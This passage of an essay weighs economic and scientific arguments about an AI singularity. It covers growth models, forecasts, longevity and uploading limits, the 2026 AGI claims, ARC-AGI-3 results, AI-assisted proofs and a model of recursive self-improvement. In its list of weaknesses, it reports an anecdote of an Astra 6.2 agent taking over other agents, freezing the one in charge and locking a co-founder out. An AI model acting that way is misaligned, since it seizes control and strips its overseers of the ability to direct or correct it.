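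Aghion and colleagues derive this steady growth in a more general model, as one possible explanation for why growth has stayed fairly constant through two centuries of automation. In their simulation, workers end up with about two-thirds of income while doing almost none of the tasks, because the tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion under full automation. If machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, and past discoveries make new ones easy enough, output becomes infinite at a definite date. They class Kurzweil's 2045 singularity as the first kind and Vinge's as the second, although Vinge had said in 1998 that he never meant an actual infinity. They also show that, under the Cobb-Douglas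 assumption, output can become infinite even while people still do some of the tasks. Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Phil Trammell with a correct one.

Full automation doesn't remove every bottleneck to growth. If good ideas are running out, better researchers don't increase the number left to find. Natural laws also constrain some tasks, as thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants. Computers have become about $10^{11}$ times faster since the Second World War without any visible acceleration in economic growth, which Aghion and colleagues regard as a warning.

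### Tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus of Yale tried to find out which of these worlds we live in. He defines an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year and argues that whether one occurs depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. The table below illustrates this with made-up quantities. Human work stays fixed, machine work increases, and both have equal weight at the start.

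| Increase in machine work | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 96 times |
| 1 million times | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | 42,000 times |

In Nordhaus's own simulation, the elasticity is 1.25 and information capital (computers, software and the like) improves by 10% a year. Growth is fairly ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar, unlike in Hanson's model, because machines never become perfect replacements for people.

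He then applied six tests to American data. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of them and added others, for a total of twelve indicators.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines substitute easily for workers | Ambiguous | Not included |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
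| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Left out, since a singularity could push it either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Strong for software and R&D, mild for computing equipment |
| Official figures are missing rapid growth | No | Not included |

Nordhaus extrapolated the positive trends and put the singularity around 2100 or later. The Stanford team found "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral.

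Even the two strong ratings are weaker than they look, because both indicators were already rising before modern AI. The team compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so an existing trend can count as strong evidence just by continuing. A more telling indicator measures how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up paying for capital instead of labour, across the whole supply chain. This share would reach 100% if machines could make more machines without people. For electronics, it is flat or slightly falling.

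Economists disagree about whether productivity has picked up. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished by the Australian site The Nightly, estimates 1.9%, just under the long-run average. It also cites Jason Furman of Harvard, who attributes roughly 90% of growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on data centres and related capital. On that reading, the boost came largely from building AI rather than using it. Brynjolfsson's lab later rated labour productivity as neutral.

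### Demand, and the range of forecasts

Cheaper computing also adds little to growth unless demand for it rises enough. The Australian economist John Quiggin raised this objection in 2005 and reposted it in October 2026. Suppose the price of computing halves and people buy one and a half times as much. Spending on it falls by a quarter, and after ten such halvings it is less than 6% of what it was. Computing is then a thousand times cheaper, but another halving hardly affects anyone's budget. If people bought three times as much at each halving, computing would take up a growing share of the economy.

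Nordhaus compared prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. The effect slowed growth by only about 0.1% a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share rose as its prices fell. This evidence concerns computers as products, and it would matter less if computers became workers, because they would then produce everything else people buy too.

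Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the wider debate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), asking whether AI could raise growth roughly tenfold. They found three main arguments that it could:

- **Increasing returns.** Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment produce twice as much, and they also have more ideas. For most of history, extra output fed extra people and kept this loop going. It weakened when richer families stopped having more children, but extra output could buy more AI workers.
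- **A fast-growing workforce.** The stock of AI workers could grow much faster than any human population.
- **The switch itself.** Automating most jobs within a few years would give output a very large one-off boost.

They weighed these against nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) strengthens the case a little. In its model, growth keeps accelerating even if machines and workers complement each other at any moment, because accumulating data and capital keep moving tasks from people to machines. This assumes that machines can eventually do every essential task.

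Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that growth could reach 30% a year by 2030 with estimates, based on work by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, that AI would add about 0.12% a year. The same paper quotes Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, none of the Stanford indicators would give a useful warning.

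Investors seem to expect something in between. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice that in 2026. They calculate that this spending makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold, which would be an enormous gain for one sector but far from a singularity.

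### A century in a decade

National output is a poor measure of what transhumanists hope for, because a pill that halted ageing might cost very little and barely add to it. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considered discoveries instead. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He predicted that it would achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in fifty to a hundred, and called this the "compressed 21st century".

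Amodei rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world within days. He listed five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Clever analysis can't fully replace measurements that nobody has made.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
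- **People.** Laws, habits and distrust slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expected intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, though not all. He based his estimate of a tenfold speed-up on the history of biology. He argued that the field owes much of its progress to a small number of broad tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that a small number of very able researchers keep discovering them. He inferred that more such researchers would find more such tools. This is plausible, but it's an informed guess by someone who sells AI.

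The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reached a similar figure for technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of human researchers. If AI's effort kept growing after it matched the human total, they argued, a century of progress could happen in less than a decade.

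Even if duplicated work meant that a tenfold speedup took a hundred times the research effort, an AI workforce that grew tenfold a year would supply that effort in two years. The estimate is more vulnerable to Amodei's first two limits, because increasing the amount of thinking a hundredfold doesn't increase the number of laboratories to match.

MacAskill and Moorhouse were mainly worried about institutions. If the past century's events had happened ten times as fast, less than four months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from Hiroshima, but the people in charge would have thought no faster. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, concede that even superhuman AI might not speed technology up much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation take time.

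### Longer lives

Amodei suggested that the compressed century could double the human lifespan to about 150. He called this "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. The comparison is weak because most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially from childhood infections, rather than from slowing ageing. Curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because most of the people saved would be old enough to die of something else fairly soon. A lifespan of 150 needs treatments for ageing itself, and Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest life on record.

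Greater intelligence can't easily shorten the time it takes to test such a treatment. Researchers have proposed a trial called TAME, which would give the diabetes drug metformin to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years. It would test whether the drug delays the diseases of old age, not whether it extends life. A decade is long enough to finish one such trial and start another. Thousands of AI researchers could run many trials at once, but if developing the treatment takes several rounds of learning from patients, those rounds have to happen in order.

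Amodei replied that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect any effect. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, went through in about nine months. But a pandemic infects enough people in a few weeks to show whether a vaccine works, whereas ageing is slow. He also hoped for biomarkers, such as a blood test that shows how fast someone is ageing, which could shorten trials to months. Researchers would still have to check that a drug that improves the test result also makes people live longer, which would mean following at least one group of patients into old age.

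Someone who took a successful drug at 60 would not reach 150 for another ninety years. By the end of Amodei's decade, then, people could claim at most to have a treatment that should extend life to that age. That might be enough for a transhumanist who only needs to live until the next improvement.

### Molecular manufacturing

Waiting for results is less of an obstacle for Drexler's nanotechnology, because chemical experiments take hours or days. Chan and colleagues list large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing among the things an intelligence explosion might bring forward. But nobody knows how well it could work. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency such systems might eventually reach could not be reliably predicted.

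Molecular machines already build things in living cells, but they work in water, use a limited set of materials, and make many mistakes. Drexler wanted machines that would place atoms precisely in a much wider range of structures. Researchers need tools that don't exist yet to build the first of these machines.

Researchers have made progress on one route, which Drexler proposed in 1981 and which starts with custom-made proteins. In 2024 David Baker won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. AI has therefore already sped up a design step that Drexler thought important. Getting from a designed protein to a general-purpose factory would still take a long series of inventions, and a person or robot would have to make and test the parts for each one.

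This goal matters most for growth. If tiny factories could copy themselves from cheap materials, Hanson's doubling times of weeks would no longer require conventional mines and power stations to double as quickly. Without something similar, such rapid growth is hard to believe.

### Uploading and brain interfaces

Amodei thought uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, but expected it to take longer than the five to ten years his forecast covered, even with powerful AI. The size of the human brain supports his view. It has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fruit fly brain that scientists finished mapping in 2024. In the same year, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue. The map took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample.

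AI helps greatly with tracing neurons through such images, and faster microscopes would help with the rest. But a wiring map alone is not enough to reproduce a mind. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how they change with experience. Scientists have to measure these things in living tissue, so the main limit is missing data.

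Brain interfaces already exist in a modest form. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a computer cursor at about 8 bits per second. That can change a paralysed person's life, but it falls well short of the 100 bits per second that Vinge hoped for. Every further electrode has to stay safely in someone's brain for years, so trials limit the pace of progress here as well.

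Kurzweil's schedule has people well on the way to upgrading themselves by the time machines match human intelligence. His dates for medicine and nanotechnology have failed or look certain to, but his date for AI still looks reasonable, so AI would have to invent most of the upgrades. If powerful AI arrives in 2029 and major medical advances take the five to ten years Amodei estimates, they would come between 2034 and 2039, fairly close to what Kurzweil hopes for. Uploading would come later and miss Moravec's deadline.

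### Slow adoption

These estimates concern when something becomes possible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important date is when people put AI to use, and that this will take decades. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around many small motors, which took some forty years.

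They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption as separate stages, and expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is sepsis-warning software used in American hospitals. It had looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Even rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't remove the need to discover such failures in real hospitals.

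Amodei also lists people and institutions among his limits, so the disagreement with him is narrower than it seems. It is about whether AI mostly joins existing organisations or replaces them. A hospital that buys an AI system has to retrain its staff and change its procedures. A new company staffed almost entirely by AI, which is closer to what Hanson had in mind, would have much less to reorganise. But it would still have to deal with customers, suppliers and permit offices that move at a human pace.

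Software should be the easiest case for the fast view, because it needs no factories and few permits. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied it in 2026, and MIT Sloan described their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

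The bottleneck arithmetic gives a rough idea of what might be happening. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30% gain in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work of producing a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is crude, because more activity isn't the same as more speed and the 180% increase behind the 2.8 figure is the top of the range. The result fits the weak-link view, and the downloads fit Quiggin's point about demand.

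These figures are for AI that helps programmers. If AI also learned to review, test and decide what is worth building, less of the work would stay slow, and the same arithmetic would give much larger gains. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the tools people have used so far, but Amodei's forecast is about a system that could also do the other 64% of the work.

In a disputed case from biology, Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group is right, Claude may still have contributed usefully, but it started from years of laboratory work by people. The case would then be an example of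 AI speeding up the last part of a discovery, and poor evidence that AI could have replaced the previous four years of work.

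## Autumn 2026: whether human-level AI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later say AGI was created around that time, perhaps with that model. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, such as by filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived".

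The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man defined AGI or said what would count as evidence of it. Both lead companies that gain if people believe them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

The claim wasn't new either. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay, because language models could already do things nobody had trained them to do. Brockman and Huang must have meant something more than that, but they didn't say what.

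Larger claims followed in November, after a researcher at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. On 22 November Elon Musk responded to a post about the problem by saying that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, and added "Welcome to the singularity". El Cronista (2026) notes that he did not name a model or give specific evidence. A proof is evidence of ability in one field, but superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires outperforming the best people in practically every field. The proof also doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development, which a singularity in Chalmers's sense requires.

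Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old. This is a good reply if superintelligence includes physical skill, but Musk could say that he meant only intellectual work. The comparison with teenage drivers is also a little unfair, since they have spent 17 years learning how objects and people move before their first lesson.

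*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thought models already had the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field but lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He reasoned that models will be intelligent enough to automate all AI research because it is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.

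This assumes that tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that whoever can do the hardest can do the rest. That isn't true of people or, so far, of AI. In July, Claude agents did all the engineering for two AI research projects, but the original researchers still rejected the results. The gaps Wang lists may also take a long time to close. One is experimentation, which Amodei expects to be the main thing that slows down biology.

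### Two scores on the same test

The strongest independent evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the nonprofit ARC Prize. The test puts a program in an unfamiliar environment, something like a simple video game, with no written instructions. The program has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and plan its moves. The best model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another.

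The difference comes from the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard set-up is the same for every company's models, while the other set-up uses an adapter that preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next. An environment takes many requests to finish, so without the adapter the model loses some of what it has worked out and has to infer it again.

The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the higher one is arguably better for comparing it with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So it is reasonable to call Astra human-level or better on this test, at least with the adapter.

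ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". Toby Walsh, who had doubted the singularity in 2016, told Information Age that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems but leaves out much of the rest of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, compared Astra against a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's conversation game to the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society found that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. For Turing's game, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

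It also listed scores OpenAI had reported, including 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of using an ordinary computer), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The spread shows that Astra's abilities are uneven, but determining which are below human level requires knowing how well people do on the same tasks.

### Definitions that list abilities

Two published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) try to cover the whole range of abilities. One of them, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving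 them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't raise its total score. This makes sense for a test of *human-level* AI, because being far better than people at one thing doesn't make up for being worse at another. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A successor that still couldn't store them but was perfect at everything else would score 90%, which sounds close to human level even though a person who could never remember anything new would struggle to keep most jobs.

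*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how broad a system is from how well it performs.

| Level | Standard |
| --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

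A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level, "emerging". The best systems of late 2026 clearly rank higher in mathematics and programming. "Competent" seems a defensible overall rating, though someone who gave more weight to learning new skills could defend a lower one. The definition has no fixed list of tasks, so it can't settle the disagreement.

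### What the systems still fail at

By late November companies had released newer models than the original Astra, including Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon, but several weaknesses remained.

- **Physical skill.** LeCun's examples stand. Neither Hendrycks's definition nor DeepMind's requires physical skill, but HLMI does.
- **Learning from experience.** A person who does a job for a year gets better at it. A model's learned numbers normally stay fixed after training, so it depends on notes and on whatever text its software shows it. The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much such support can matter even within a single game.
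- **Reliability.** In November Zvi Mowshowitz passed on an account from a small company where an Astra 6.2 agent took over a group of other agents, froze the one in charge and locked a co-founder out. It is only one anecdote, but an employer would not expect this from a competent person.
- **Writing.** Mowshowitz also found that AI systems remain "remarkably bad" at prose, although some testers praised Gemini Neon's. This is a better reply to Musk than self-driving is, because writing is plainly intellectual work.
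- **Originality.** Goertzel told Musser that Astra didn't do anything he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Whether human-level AI has arrived therefore depends on which of the usual tests one applies.

| Test | Has AI passed it? | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing's 1950 standard | Yes | GPT-4.5 passed easily in 2025 |
| OpenAI's: better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | High scores on some kinds of work, but no agreed list of what counts |
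| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | No | Robots, among other things |
| Research test: does AI research as well as people | Not yet | People still set the direction and judge the results |

### The mathematics

The results of October and November are the best evidence against Goertzel's comment about creativity, which he made before they appeared. They call for caution, though, because companies announced them faster than mathematicians could read them.

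OpenAI made the first big claim in early September, when it said that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The task is to determine whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down after a finite time, which would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. The mathematician Alain Connes had said in 2000 that the seven problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". The model took 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

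The result covers a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force, but the proof doesn't settle what happens without one. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. OpenAI used Astra for that step. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with the discovery, because abilities spread over several systems don't show that any one of them is general.

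Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had posted related results on the same day, and a dispute over credit followed. On 20 November mathematicians were saying that OpenAI's proof appeared correct but still needed full vetting, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. In December it still hadn't won as much confidence as the Riemann proof. One reason was the complaint that OpenAI had relied on earlier work more than it admitted, according to a BBC report relayed in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

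On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 can be counted as established theorems. In late November, Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* said confirmation was still likely to take some time.

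### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula dating back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't be more than about 550, and a similar limit holds for much larger numbers.

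In August Anthropic reported that Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved an older result about the zeta function while trying. One of OpenAI's October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros can lie. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

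On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Anthropic mathematician Alpöge claimed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Public knowledge of how they divided the work comes from his own four-page note, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises.

1. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. It uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers.
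2. He found a substitute for that technique, a chain of mathematical transformations.
3. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, along with other crucial steps near the end, where Alpöge says it "far outpaced me".

He admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude supplied. He used a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released and has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used, so nobody else can tell exactly how much Claude contributed. Claude did not work autonomously. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he had prepared for this problem for years and could steer the model in the right direction.

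Alpöge released no ordinary proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which lists four checks:

1. **The statement is the right one.** The code proves the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well before anyone had a proof to fit to it.
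2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did several others in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

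The communities certified only the original hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked a generalised version that covers a family of related functions, and he found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). An error now seems very unlikely, because it would have to be in the statement, which specialists had vetted, or in several separately written checkers at once.

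A proof can be correct without anyone fully understanding it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" by the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis but noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had guessed in October that people and machines might solve the problem by 2050. After the proof, he said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

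That may change as people work through the argument. By the end of November the Lean code had been cut from 17.4 million lines to about 76,000. Mowshowitz says Anthropic did this with Claude, while Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, credits a team of mathematicians. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that in early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's rules require publication and two years of scrutiny.

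Claude also translated an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, using dozens of agents. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to do the same thing, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. He has a point, since mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. But the result matters for Marcus's bet with Brundage, because one of the ten tasks is to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check.

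The Riemann proof is much stronger evidence of original work, and it makes it hard to maintain that AI only recombines what people already know how to do. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because an expert chose the approach and software such as Lean can automatically reject a wrong proof. Researchers have no comparable way to check whether an idea for a new AI system is worth a month of computing.

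### Whether human level is the right threshold

These results make "human-level" an awkward description. The best systems are far better than most people at mathematics but worse than children at handling objects. If they ever become at least as good as people at everything, they may already be far better at most things.

A recent model suggests that the singularity doesn't depend on such a day. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences considers a small improvement in AI's research ability and asks whether its effect grows or fades over later rounds of development. It grows when

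$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1.$$

Here $a$ is how much the improvement could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The condition is close to the one Cunningham and colleagues found, but $\chi$ also accounts for the organisation using the AI. Suppose $a$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 2. If half of the gain survives, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 0.75 and the effect fades. If the company gets better at checking and using the AI's work, so that 80% survives, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the AI is no more capable.

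An industry can also cross the threshold collectively. If two companies each have internal feedback of 0.7, neither can sustain the process alone. But if each also gains 0.4 from the other's published or copied improvements, the combined figure is 1.1, which is above the threshold. Hanson's world of shared progress could therefore have an intelligence explosion without any single company pulling ahead.

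Crossing the threshold doesn't have to be dramatic either, because just above it the feedback looks like ordinary acceleration. Fast progress doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, since more compute speeds up progress in this model without changing $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$. Delay also limits how fast the feedback can grow. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, its effect takes at least ten months to double, however much the company spends.

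In Burtsev's reference case, the feedback could stop before human-level AI arrives. He sets present capability at 0, AGI at 0.5 and the limit of current methods at 1, and lets $\sigma$ rise as $2/(1-x)$, where $x$ is capability. If the surviving gain $\chi a$ stays at 3, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when $x$ is one third, and is 0.75 at AGI. These positions are illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities well enough to locate the real threshold. The example shows that human-level AI and self-amplifying progress are separate events that can come in either order.

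There is still a good case for keeping the milestone. Burtsev names human review among the factors that can limit $\chi$. More generally, human labour stops being a bottleneck in research when AI can do the last necessary part about as well as a person, at a price a company will pay. Reaching that point depends on the system's weakest necessary ability, so proving the Riemann hypothesis brings it closer only if mathematics was one of the bottlenecks.

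Automatic checking can sometimes remove a bottleneck without human-level AI. No human referee could have read 17 million lines of proof, but Lean checked them in a day, so no AI had to become as good as a referee. AI researchers may be able to do the same where they can measure success automatically, as they can with the cost of training. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a research direction is promising or a new model is safe to use, so human-level judgement is still the milestone to watch for in those tasks.

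The date of the milestone also depends on why someone cares about it. For someone worried about an intelligence explosion, it arrives when human labour stops limiting AI research, while a transhumanist waiting for a treatment for ageing needs human labour to stop limiting work in laboratories and clinics.
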